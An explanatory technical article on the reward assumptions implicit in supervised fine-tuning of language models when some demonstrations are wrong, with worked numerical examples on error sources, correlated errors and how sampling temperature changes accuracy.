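# Reward assumptions in supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that contain errors

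## What is supervised fine-tuning, and when is a demonstration wrong?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a task by training it on example answers. It starts from a pretrained model, which has already learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers collect demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with an answer, and adjust the model's parameters to make those answers more probable. They use SFT to make models follow instructions, solve mathematics problems step by step or write code. It often comes before reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training favours the ones that score well.

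The demonstrator is the person, group or model that wrote the demonstrations. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) describes some widely used collections. LIMA holds about 1,000 pairs, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Alpaca-Cleaned holds 52,000 pairs generated by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Tülu-v2 mixes 326,000 pairs from many sources.

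Writers on SFT usually assume that the demonstrator is good at the task. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) refer to high-quality pairs and expert-written answers, and warn that the result depends heavily on that quality. But the training rule gives every demonstration the same weight whatever its quality, which amounts to an assumption about reward, and it pushes the model towards a wrong answer exactly as it would towards a right one.

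### The loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt x, it assigns a probability to every possible first token, then to every possible second token given the first, and so on until it produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y, made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these steps:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

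SFT minimises the average negative logarithm of this probability over the demonstrations:

L(π) = −E[log π(y|x)]

Suppose a demonstration answers the prompt "What is 7 × 8?" with "56", which consists of two tokens, "5" and "6" (leaving out the end marker). If the model gives "5" a probability of 0.8 and then "6" a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.4. The loss on this demonstration is −log 0.8 − log 0.5, or about 0.92 with natural logarithms. If training raises both probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.21.

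Suppose instead that the demonstration contains "54", and that the model gives "4" a probability of 0.3 after "5". The loss starts at 1.43, and training lowers it in the same way, by making "4" more probable and "6" and every other token less probable. No term in the formula depends on the correct value of 7 × 8. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's actions without an explicit reward.

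### Policies and rewards

Measuring whether the model's answers are any good takes a second quantity, and the vocabulary for it comes from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy whose situations are prompts and whose actions are answers, which is why its probabilities carry the symbol π. A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores answer y to prompt x. The expected reward of a policy is its average score when the prompts come from the task and the policy writes the answers:

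J(π) = E_x E_{y∼π(·|x)} [r(x,y)]

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, call this the value of the policy. The SFT loss uses the probabilities the model assigns to answers the demonstrator wrote, while J uses the scores of answers the model writes itself.

Joshi and colleagues treat the entire answer as a single action with a single score. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which each episode has one situation, one choice and one reward. They don't treat each new token as an action, with the prompt plus everything written so far as the situation, because appending a token has a perfectly predictable effect and the score normally arrives only once the answer is complete. The policy is the same under either description, since the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the whole answer. But scoring the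 whole answer at once gives less detail, because a 200-line proof with one slip gets a single number that doesn't show where the slip is.

The simplest reward is binary, with r(x,y) = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Expected reward is then accuracy. A policy that answers one prompt correctly 70% of the time and another 90% has J = 0.8 over the pair. Binary reward suits arithmetic, code that must pass tests and factual questions much better than essays or advice. Joshi and colleagues also consider rewards anywhere between 0 and 1.

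Many different responses can be correct under a binary reward. "56", "7 × 8 = 56" and "The answer is 56" all score 1. Joshi and colleagues stress that the set of complete, correct solutions to an olympiad problem is unfathomably large, since solutions can differ in method, detail, wording and even spacing. A model needs to produce only one of them. Two policies that express their answers quite differently can therefore both have J = 1, and a model can be as accurate as its demonstrator without resembling it.

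### The demonstrator as a mixture

A wrong demonstration is one whose true binary reward is 0, and the error rate ε is the share of demonstrations that are wrong. Writing q(y|x) for the probability that the demonstrator gives answer y to prompt x, one can split it into two parts:

q = (1 − ε)·q⁺ + ε·q⁻

Here q⁺ is the demonstrator's distribution over correct answers and q⁻ its distribution over wrong ones. The split requires no assumption about how the errors arose, because every answer is either right or wrong. It also implies that the demonstrator's expected reward is J(q) = 1 − ε.

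Suppose the demonstrator in the multiplication example is wrong with probability ε = 0.2, and always writes "54" when it is wrong. When it is right, it writes "56" 60% of the time and "7 × 8 = 56" 40% of the time. A demonstration is then "56" with probability 0.48, "7 × 8 = 56" with probability 0.32 and "54" with probability 0.20.

A single ε for a whole dataset does not show how errors are distributed across prompts. An error rate of 0.2 might mean that the demonstrator has a one in five chance of getting each prompt wrong. It could also mean that the demonstrator always fails on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest, so the data contain no correct answers for that fifth. Strictly, ε in the mixture should therefore depend on the prompt, and the dataset's error rate is its average. Many datasets have only one demonstration per prompt, and counting right and wrong answers in them cannot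 distinguish these two cases.

### Where wrong demonstrations come from

Demonstrations written by people can contain many errors. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, audited BIRD Train, a collection of questions about databases, each paired with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data. Experts examined about 2,500 randomly chosen items and corrected the query in 52.1% of them. In total, 61.1% of items had an error in the query, the question or the accompanying background notes. One question was about tweets with over 1,000 likes, but its reference query selected tweets with more than 10. Zhu and Choi collected the corrected items for reinforcement learning, but a question with its reference query has the same form as a demonstration, so the audit gives a fair idea of the errors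 SFT on the original set would have copied.

An ε above one half is surprisingly high for a standard dataset. The experts applied a strict checklist, under which a query fails if, for instance, it returns one film when several tie for the most ratings. Still, a second expert had to confirm each correction, and an automatic test required the corrected query to return a different result from the original, so the corrections were not just matters of style. Zhu and Choi do not claim to have found every error, and a measured error rate depends heavily on how thorough the check is. An earlier check of part of the same training set found errors in only 18.2% of problems, and the language model that Zhu and Choi used as a first reviewer caught only 24.5% of the errors.

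Answers copied from another model include that model's mistakes. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,000 questions with worked reasoning copied from one of Google's Gemini models. Their grader judged 53.6% of the answers correct, and 63.0% in a later version of the set. They knowingly kept the wrong answers. Since they chose the questions partly for difficulty, the rate is weak evidence of how often the same model would be wrong on ordinary questions.

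Faulty answer keys introduce errors less directly. Developers often generate many answers with a model and keep those that match a key, so when the key is wrong, they keep wrong answers and discard correct ones. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong keys and 9 ambiguous questions in a check of 1,000 problems from the test portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The training portion may differ. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the solutions in NuminaMath, a far larger collection of 860,000 problems, are not guaranteed to be correct, and describes a separate procedure for computing more reliable answers.

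Careful people sometimes disagree about which answers are wrong. Annotators for *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark of machine-written mathematics, judged whether answers were correct and sorted the faulty ones into errors of expression, logic and computation. Their agreement was 0.87 for the simple answers and 0.76 for the challenging ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The true reward may therefore be binary, but any record of it is uncertain, especially for hard problems.

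### Scattered errors and shared errors

Two datasets with the same ε can contain very different wrong answers. Suppose 100 people answer an arithmetic question and 40 get it right. If the other 60 make unrelated slips and write 60 different numbers, the errors are scattered, and the correct number is by far the most common answer even though most people are wrong. If all 60 forget the same step and write the same number, that number is a shared error, and it is more common than the correct one. ε is 0.6 in both cases, and only the shape of q⁻ differs.

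Language models often make the same mistakes, so a developer who gathers answers from several of them can't simply trust the most common one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

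In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the failing models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple choice probably exaggerates the effect, because it offers only a few wrong answers and test writers make some of them tempting. Free-form answers leave more room for errors to differ. Even so, pooling answers from several strong models does not guarantee that a dataset will be free of their shared errors.

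A shared error can also be a habit repeated across prompts. Many BIRD queries that should count each user once count some users repeatedly, because the annotators left out the SQL keyword DISTINCT. The same omission leads to different wrong answers on different questions. When Zhu and Choi trained a model by reinforcement learning on the uncorrected data, it used DISTINCT correctly in only 5 of the 30 test problems that needed it.

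### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Demonstrations for mathematics usually contain a chain of reasoning followed by a final answer, and either can be right when the other is wrong. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 by cancelling the two 6s, an invalid method that produces the correct result, 1/4. In the output of a small model, the paper's annotators found several other unsound routes to correct answers, including inferring a general rule from a few cases, dividing by a quantity that might have been zero, and "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after muddled reasoning that does not lead to it. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model often memorized such answers during pretraining.

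Correct answers come with invalid reasoning more often as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studies computer-generated school math problems, for which a program can check both the reasoning and the answer. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of the model's correct answers came with invalid reasoning, compared with 31.6% on problems with 23 operations. A developer who checked only the final answers and kept the correct 23-operation solutions as demonstrations would see no errors, but nearly a third of those demonstrations would contain invalid reasoning.

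In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) deliberately separate errors in the reasoning from errors in the final answer. One of their GSM8K problems has a correct derivation that ends in 18 students. They can corrupt a step, multiplying where the solution should divide, and carry the mistake through to a final answer of 72. They can also corrupt the step but restore the 18 at the end, or leave the derivation intact and put a wrong number after it.

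Whether each version counts as a wrong demonstration depends on what r scores. Joshi and colleagues have in mind a "full credit complete answer", which would exclude anything with a broken derivation. Reinforcement learning for mathematics typically rewards only the final answer, so the version with the bad step and the restored 18 would score 1, and the sound derivation with the wrong last number would score 0. The SFT loss covers every token of both versions, so when a model trains on the sound derivation, nearly all the tokens that become more probable are ones a teacher would approve.

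## In what sense does fine-tuning give every demonstration the maximal reward?

The SFT loss contains no reward, so any claim about the reward it assumes is an interpretation. These claims describe an implicit reward, the reward function under which the training rule would make sense. Researchers have found at least four ways to interpret SFT as having one, and the resulting rewards differ. Some interpretations give every demonstration a reward of exactly 1. Under inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, a right answer can receive a lower reward than a wrong one.

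Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, of which A and C are right and B is wrong. Before training, the model gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2. We call this starting model the reference model, π_ref. The demonstrations are 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, and these shares are the demonstrator's distribution, q. Both the reference model and the demonstrator are right 70% of the time.

### A weight of 1 in the log-likelihood

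The simplest interpretation puts a reward in front of each log-probability. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, mainly study how to learn from answers with negative rewards, but they also describe the simpler option of leaving those answers out. Training then maximises

Σ_y q(y|x) · R(x,y) · log π(y|x)

over the answers with positive reward. Ordinary SFT is the special case in which R is 1 for every answer in the data. For the example, the SFT objective is

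0.6 · log π(A) + 0.1 · log π(C) + 0.3 · log π(B)

With the true rewards in place of R, the last term would vanish, because B is wrong. SFT keeps it at full weight.

A reward is maximal only relative to a scale. Fine-tuning gives every demonstration a weight of 1, which is the maximum for binary rewards and for the rewards between 0 and 1 that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses to connect SFT to reinforcement learning. Setting R to 5 or 0.2 for every demonstration would scale the objective by that factor but leave the best policy unchanged, because the weights would still be equal.

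The formula also does not specify the reward of answers the demonstrator never gives. For these answers q is 0, so the term disappears whatever the value of R. The objective is therefore the same whether we assume that all of these answers are wrong or that all of them are right.

A reward-weighted log-likelihood is also different from expected reward. A policy that always answers A has a true expected reward of 1, the highest possible. But it gives B and C a probability of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so it gets the worst possible score under the SFT objective.

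### A reward for reproducing the demonstration

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, compare gradients instead of objectives. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. Reinforcement learning follows the gradient of expected reward, which for one prompt is

∇J = Σ_y r(x,y) · ∇π(y|x)

= Σ_y π(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)

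= E_{y∼π} [r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

The second line follows from the rule that ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π. The third line, the policy gradient, is the same sum written as an average over the model's own answers, so an algorithm can estimate it by sampling answers from the model and scoring them.

SFT on a demonstrated answer y* follows ∇log π(y*|x). To turn this into an average over the model's own answers as well, Wu and colleagues first write it as a sum in which only one term survives. The symbol 1[y = y*] stands for 1 if y is the demonstrated answer and 0 otherwise:

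∇log π(y*|x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y|x)

They then multiply and divide each term by π(y|x), which changes nothing as long as the model gives y* some probability:

= Σ_y π(y|x) · (1[y = y*] / π(y|x)) · ∇log π(y|x)

= E_{y∼π} [(1/π(y|x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇log π(y|x)]

The last line matches the policy gradient with the reward r = 1[y = y*], except for the factor 1/π. So SFT is equivalent to letting the model write answers, giving a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the demonstration and 0 for anything else, and then dividing each reward by the model's probability of writing that answer.

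This reward has little to do with correctness. If the demonstration for 7 × 8 is "56", the answer "7 × 8 = 56" gets 0, though it is also correct. If the demonstration is "54", then "54" gets 1 and "56" gets 0. When a dataset contains both demonstrations for the same prompt, the reward for "56" changes from one training step to the next, so unlike a true reward, it is not a fixed function of prompt and answer.

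In the example, the initial values of 1/π are 2 for A, about 3.3 for B and 5 for C. These factors compensate for how rarely the model would write each answer itself. For instance, it would write C in 20% of attempts, and 0.2 × 5 = 1. Each demonstration therefore contributes its ∇log π with a weight of 1, just as it does in the gradient of the log-likelihood.

Wu and colleagues regard the factor 1/π as a fault. It is very large when the model assigns a demonstration a low probability, and they blame this for unstable training and poor performance on new problems. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels the factor, leaving the gradient of π(y*|x) itself. Training therefore maximises the demonstration's probability instead of its logarithm.

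The 1/π factor has a real effect, but a smaller one than its size suggests. Suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. The derivative of log π(y*) with respect to that answer's score is 1 − π(y*), which can never exceed 1. It is 0.5 for A, 0.8 for C and 0.7 for B. Without the factor, the derivatives would be 0.25, 0.16 and 0.21. SFT thus pushes hardest on C, the answer with the lowest probability, whereas maximising the plain probability pushes hardest on A. C happens to be right here, but the least likely answer could as easily be a mistake to which the pretrained model rightly gave a low probability.

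An earlier paper, *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020), approached the same connection starting from expected reward. It used a policy gradient that learns from fixed demonstrations instead of answers the model writes. A model that explores freely tends to get stuck producing gibberish with zero reward. The exact-match reward would be an extreme case, since a model might never reproduce a particular 200-line proof by chance. Wu and colleagues accordingly call their rewriting "solely" a "theoretical lens", and running SFT doesn't require sampling answers. They leave the idea of rewarding demonstrations according to their quality to future work.

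### A reward for anything the demonstrator might write

A more generous rule would give a reward of 1 to every answer that the demonstrator might have given, and 0 to the rest. Joshi and colleagues define this support reward as

r(x,y) = 1 if q(y|x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. The support reward is the same function at every training step, unlike an exact-match reward. If the demonstrator sometimes writes "56" and sometimes "7 × 8 = 56", both answers always get reward 1.

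Joshi and colleagues introduce the support reward for a proof in which they assume that the demonstrator is optimal. They show that a policy that does well under the support reward then also does well under the true one. An optimal demonstrator gives only answers with the highest available reward. A policy whose expected support reward is 0.95 gives answers the demonstrator could have given 95% of the time. Because true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining 5% can put its expected true reward at most 0.05 below the optimum. Aiming for the support reward is then safe, even if it marks some good answers as bad because the demonstrator would never write them.

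The argument fails if the demonstrator makes any mistakes. In the example, B is in the support, so a policy that always answers B has a perfect support reward and a true reward of 0. An answer that the demonstrator gives once in a million prompts counts as much as one it gives every day. If the demonstrator is itself a language model, softmax gives every possible string of tokens a nonzero probability, so the support contains every answer, including all the wrong ones, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely tokens.

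SFT does not maximise the support reward either. A policy that always answers A would earn the maximum support reward, but the SFT objective rules it out. The support reward is best understood as the assumption that would justify learning from demonstrations without checking them, namely that anything the demonstrator might say is fully correct.

### The reward that inverse reinforcement learning recovers

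Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. To apply it to language models, researchers usually assume that the demonstrator maximises reward while staying close to a reference model. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The demonstrator's supposed objective is then

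E_{y∼π} [r(x,y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where β is a positive number that sets the price of moving away from the reference. One can find the best policy by defining

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into −β · KL(π‖π_r) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π and the first is at most 0, so the maximum is at π = π_r. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

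r(x,y) = β · log(π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) both choose the reward r whose best policy, π_r, makes the demonstrations most probable. If the reward can be any function, π_r can be any distribution over the answers the reference model might give. The best fit is the demonstrator's own distribution, q. The implicit reward of an answer is therefore β · log(q/π_ref), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Leaving that constant aside, the reward is positive if the demonstrator gives the answer more often than the reference model does, and negative if less often.

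With β = 1, this log-ratio reward is log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 for A, log(0.3/0.3) = 0 for B and log(0.1/0.2) = −0.69 for C. The right answer C gets a lower reward than the wrong answer B because the demonstrator uses C only half as often as the model did before training, which might reflect only a preference in wording.

| | A (right) | C (right) | B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 1 | 0 |
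| Probability under the reference model | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Share of demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Weight in the log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Initial 1/π in the SFT gradient | 2 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Support reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-ratio reward, β = 1 | 0.18 | −0.69 | 0 |

Other papers reach similar results by different routes. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) derives the SFT loss from the objective of matching the demonstrator's distribution under a KL penalty. The derivation uses total variation as the measure of distance and makes a simplifying assumption about the initial reward. Other measures produce other losses. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that one established method of inverse reinforcement learning amounts to maximum likelihood with an added regularisation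 term. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves a token-by-token version. Because the probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, the log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens, so each token has its own share of the reward.

The result depends on the reward being unrestricted. Li, Li and colleagues give an example with three answers, a reference model that finds them equally likely, and one demonstration. SFT moves all the probability to the demonstrated answer. If rewards must lie between 0 and some ceiling R, the rewards that best explain the demonstration are R for the demonstrated answer and 0 for the other two. With R = 1 and β = 1, the corresponding policy gives the demonstrated answer a probability of only about 0.58. For that probability to reach 1, as it does under SFT, the difference in reward has to be infinite,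 which is a much stronger assumption than that the demonstrated answer is correct.

The reward also depends on a reference model, π_ref, that the SFT loss does not contain. Wang and colleagues note that log π_ref is constant during training and so contributes nothing to the gradient, which means nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. They propose a smaller learning rate as a substitute, which in their best case raised a win rate on an instruction-following test from 15.6% to 21.5%. Interpreting SFT through inverse reinforcement learning requires choosing both π_ref and β, and different choices give different rewards for the same demonstrations. For example, doubling β doubles the difference in reward between any two answers.

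### Why the assumption has to be comparative

It is tempting to simplify all this to "SFT assumes that the reward is 1". If that meant a reward of 1 for every possible answer, it would be no assumption worth making. The expected reward of any policy would be

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · 1 = 1

and always answering A, always answering B and staying with the reference model would all be equally good. The policy gradient would be zero, since the probabilities always sum to 1 and that total can't change. With a KL penalty, the best policy would be the reference model itself, and there would be no reason to train at all.

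SFT changes the model even though every weight in its objective is 1, because the answers come from the demonstrator. If the model wrote the answers and all of them had weight 1, the gradient updates would cancel on average, so the change in SFT comes entirely from the choice of which answers to train on.

Joshi and colleagues use a constant reward to distinguish earning a high reward from imitating the demonstrator. If every answer to every question is correct, a model can earn the maximum reward without seeing any data. But if there are infinitely many questions, no finite number of demonstrations is enough for it to reproduce a particular demonstrator's distribution over answers.

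Constant rewards are an old problem in inverse reinforcement learning. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the example of a reward of zero everywhere, under which all policies are optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward cannot be identified even when the optimal behaviour is known perfectly. They show how far adding an entropy term, which favours varied behaviour, narrows the possible rewards. A KL penalty also narrows them when each prompt gets a single answer. Once β and π_ref are fixed, the log-ratio determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt, and this constant does not affect which answer is better.

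More demonstrations do not rule out the constant reward, because a demonstration can show that an answer is good but not that another answer is bad. Joshi and colleagues imagine questions with two possible answers, 0 and 1, where only 0 is correct. A demonstrator who is always right writes 0 every time. However many of these demonstrations there are, they fit the hypothesis that both answers are correct as well as they fit the hypothesis that only 0 is.

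In SFT, the missing comparison comes from the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Making "54" more probable makes the other answers, taken together, less probable. A reward that justifies this shift must rank demonstrated answers above undemonstrated ones. The exact-match and support rewards give demonstrated answers 1 and undemonstrated answers 0. The log-ratio reward separates them further, because an answer that the demonstrator never gives gets a reward of log 0, or minus infinity.

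Among answers that both the demonstrator and the model give, the comparison holds only on average. Under the log-ratio reward, the demonstrator's average score minus the reference model's average score is always

β · [KL(q‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖q)]

which can't be negative. In the example the demonstrator averages 0.04 and the reference model −0.05. The demonstrator thus appears better, although both are right exactly 70% of the time. The implicit reward has counted a preference for A over C as an improvement in quality.

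### Does maximum likelihood assume anything about reward?

A statistician could object that SFT doesn't assume any reward, because maximising the log-likelihood is a standard way to estimate a probability distribution from samples. Someone who estimates how often students write "54" for 7 × 8 is not assuming that "54" is correct. SFT minimises KL(q‖π), averaged over prompts, where q is the distribution of demonstrated responses and π is the model's distribution, and neither contains a reward. Pretraining uses the same loss, and few people would say that training on web text assumes that all of the text is correct.

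Joshi and colleagues discuss a result in which maximum likelihood produces a distribution close to the demonstrator's if the demonstrator belongs to a small enough set of candidates. That part of the result does not involve reward. When the two distributions are close, their expected rewards are also close, whichever answers are correct. We can therefore predict that a well-fitted model will be about as accurate as its demonstrator without assuming that the demonstrator is ever correct.

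The objection is right about the estimation, but a developer rarely wants an estimate for its own sake. Suppose two teams fit the same model to the same worksheets. One uses it to simulate a class of students so that trainee teachers can practise spotting errors, and needs the model to write the wrong answer "54" as often as the students do. The other uses it as a tutor, so each "54" is a failure, and the fitted distribution is the right policy only if the demonstrations deserved to be copied. Both teams use the same loss, but the second makes an assumption about reward when it uses the fitted model as if it maximised reward.

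A sensible team might still deploy the tutor, knowing that 30% of its demonstrations were wrong, because the team had nothing better. The team would not believe that every demonstration has reward 1, but its training would be the same as if it did, since equal weights don't reflect what the team knows about the errors.

Some methods also use the fitted model as a source of rewards. Li, Vu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 demonstrations and then continued with reinforcement learning, using each token's log-ratio as its reward. They used a copy of the model from halfway through SFT as π_ref. When they changed a multiplier from 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution about overtime pay, the wrong digit received a low reward. The extra training also improved on SFT in tests of instruction following with four pretrained models. These results are decent evidence that the log-ratio contains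 useful information about quality, although the altered solution is only one example and the tests mostly measure which reply a judge prefers.

Li, Li and colleagues trained models on the preferred replies from a dataset of human preferences, then compared the probabilities the models gave to preferred and rejected replies to new prompts. The SFT model gave the rejected replies higher probability, while models trained with inverse reinforcement learning did the opposite. Raw probabilities are a crude measure, since longer replies generally have lower ones, but a model can evidently imitate good answers without ranking them above bad ones.

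Treating the implicit reward as a true one can also make errors worse. If the demonstrations in the example were the same but the reference model had given A a probability of 0.8 and B and C 0.1 each, the log-ratio rewards would be −0.29 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. B would get the highest reward because the demonstrator gives that answer much more often than the reference model did. A model that fitted the demonstrations would be right 70% of the time, but one that maximised this reward, with no penalty for moving away from its starting point, would give the wrong answer, B, every time.

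## What policy does the model learn when some demonstrations are wrong?

With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, SFT reproduces the demonstrator's distribution exactly, including the mistakes. If 20% of the demonstrations are wrong, 20% of the model's sampled answers will be wrong too. Developers often make a model favour its likelier answers, which can raise its accuracy well above the demonstrator's or reduce it to zero, depending on whether the errors are spread across different wrong answers or repeat the same one. With limited data, the learned policy is harder to predict, because most of the prompts the model will face are not in its training set.

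### Why the best fit copies the mistakes

For a single prompt, the SFT loss over unlimited demonstrations is

L(π) = −Σ_y q(y|x) · log π(y|x)

Adding and subtracting Σ_y q(y|x) · log q(y|x) splits it into two parts:

L(π) = H(q) + KL(q‖π)

Here H(q) = −Σ_y q(y|x) · log q(y|x) is the entropy of the demonstrator's answers, a measure of how varied they are. It doesn't depend on the model, so training can lower the loss only by lowering the KL divergence.

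For any positive number t, log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Applying this to t = π/q for each answer the demonstrator might give, we get

−KL(q‖π) = Σ_y q · log(π/q) ≤ Σ_y q · (π/q − 1) = Σ_y π − Σ_y q ≤ 0

The last step holds because q sums to 1 over these answers and π sums to at most 1. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when π = q. The accuracy follows directly:

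J(π) = Σ_y q(y|x) · r(x,y) = 1 − ε

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) likewise let the demonstrator be any policy, good or bad, and measure only how far the model falls short of it.

When several people write the demonstrations, q is a mixture of their distributions. If they all answer the same kinds of prompt equally often, as in *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the fitted model's accuracy is the average of theirs. For example, three demonstrators who are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time produce a model that is right 80% of the time. A model that samples from the fitted distribution therefore can't be more accurate than the best demonstrator.

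The result also depends on the model being able to represent q. If it can't, its accuracy can fall below 1 − ε. Suppose a demonstrator is always right, writing "56" half the time and "7 × 8 = 56" the other half, and the model can represent only two policies. The first always writes "56". The second gives each right answer a probability of 0.3 and "54" a probability of 0.4. The first is always right, but its loss is infinite because it gives "7 × 8 = 56" no probability. SFT therefore selects the second, which has a loss of 1.20 and an accuracy of 60%. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) also gives a counterexample in which minimising the loss on expert demonstrations conflicts with satisfying a verifier.

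### How training can make a good model worse

The gradient shows how the model moves towards q. Suppose again that the model has one adjustable score z_y per answer and that softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The loss in terms of the scores is

L = −Σ_y q(y) · z_y + log Σ_y exp(z_y)

and its derivative is

∂L/∂z_y = π(y) − q(y)

Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to the derivative of the loss with respect to that score, so an answer's score rises if the model gives it a lower probability than its share of the demonstrations and falls if the model gives it a higher one. Training therefore raises a wrong answer's score whenever the model produces that answer less often than the demonstrator does.

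Suppose that before training the model answers "56" with probability 0.9 and "54" with probability 0.1, while the demonstrator writes "56" 80% of the time and "54" 20%. The derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's score is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 for "56" and 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 for "54", so training lowers the right answer's score and raises the wrong one's. With a learning rate of 1, the model's accuracy falls to about 88% after one step, 82% after five and 80% after ten, where it levels off because it matches the demonstrator's accuracy.

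The demonstrations make the model worse even though most of them are right, because each wrong one changes the score of "56" more than each right one does. The model already gives "56" a probability of 0.9, so a right demonstration raises its score by only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while a wrong one lowers it by 0.9. Since 80% of the demonstrations are right, the average change is 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.1. The score falls until the probability of "56" reaches 80%, where the average change is zero.

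A model that started at 60% would improve to 80% on the same data. Flawed demonstrations can therefore help or harm, depending on how accurate the model already is on those prompts. In a real network, prompts share parameters, so an update for one also changes the answers to others, and accuracy changes less regularly than in this example.

### Choosing likelier answers

So far the model has sampled each answer with the probability it learned. Developers can instead sharpen the distribution by setting a temperature τ below 1. Applied to whole answers, temperature raises every probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

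π_τ(y|x) = π(y|x)^{1/τ} / Σ_{y′} π(y′|x)^{1/τ}

At τ = 0.5, the model squares each probability. As τ approaches 0, only the likeliest answer remains.

Two datasets with a single prompt can each be 60% correct and still lead to different accuracy at temperature 0.5. In the first, one right answer makes up 0.6 of the demonstrations and four wrong answers make up 0.1 each. Squaring these shares gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one, so accuracy is 0.36/0.40, or 90%. In the second, three right answers make up 0.2 each and one wrong answer makes up 0.4. Squaring gives 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the right answers together and 0.16 for the wrong one, so accuracy falls to 0.12/0.28, or about 43%.

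| | Scattered errors | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | one at 0.6 | three at 0.2 each |
| Wrong answers | four at 0.1 each | one at 0.4 |
| Accuracy at temperature 1 | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy at temperature 0.5 | 90% | 43% |
| Accuracy at temperature 0.25 | 99.7% | 16% |
| Accuracy of the likeliest answer | 100% | 0% |

At low temperature, the model tends to give the answer that appears most often in the demonstrations. It can therefore answer correctly even when most demonstrations are wrong, as long as the most common right answer appears more often than any single wrong answer.

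Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstrator answers correctly except when picking completely at random, a low enough temperature always makes the model more accurate than the demonstrator, because random picks favour no particular wrong answer. They extend this to specialists. Suppose three people answer four-option questions, and each is always right on a different third of the topics and guesses on the rest. Each person is right half the time overall. On any topic, the right answer's share of the demonstrated answers is 1/2 and each wrong answer's is 1/6, so a model that picks the most likely answer combines the three people's knowledge and is always right.

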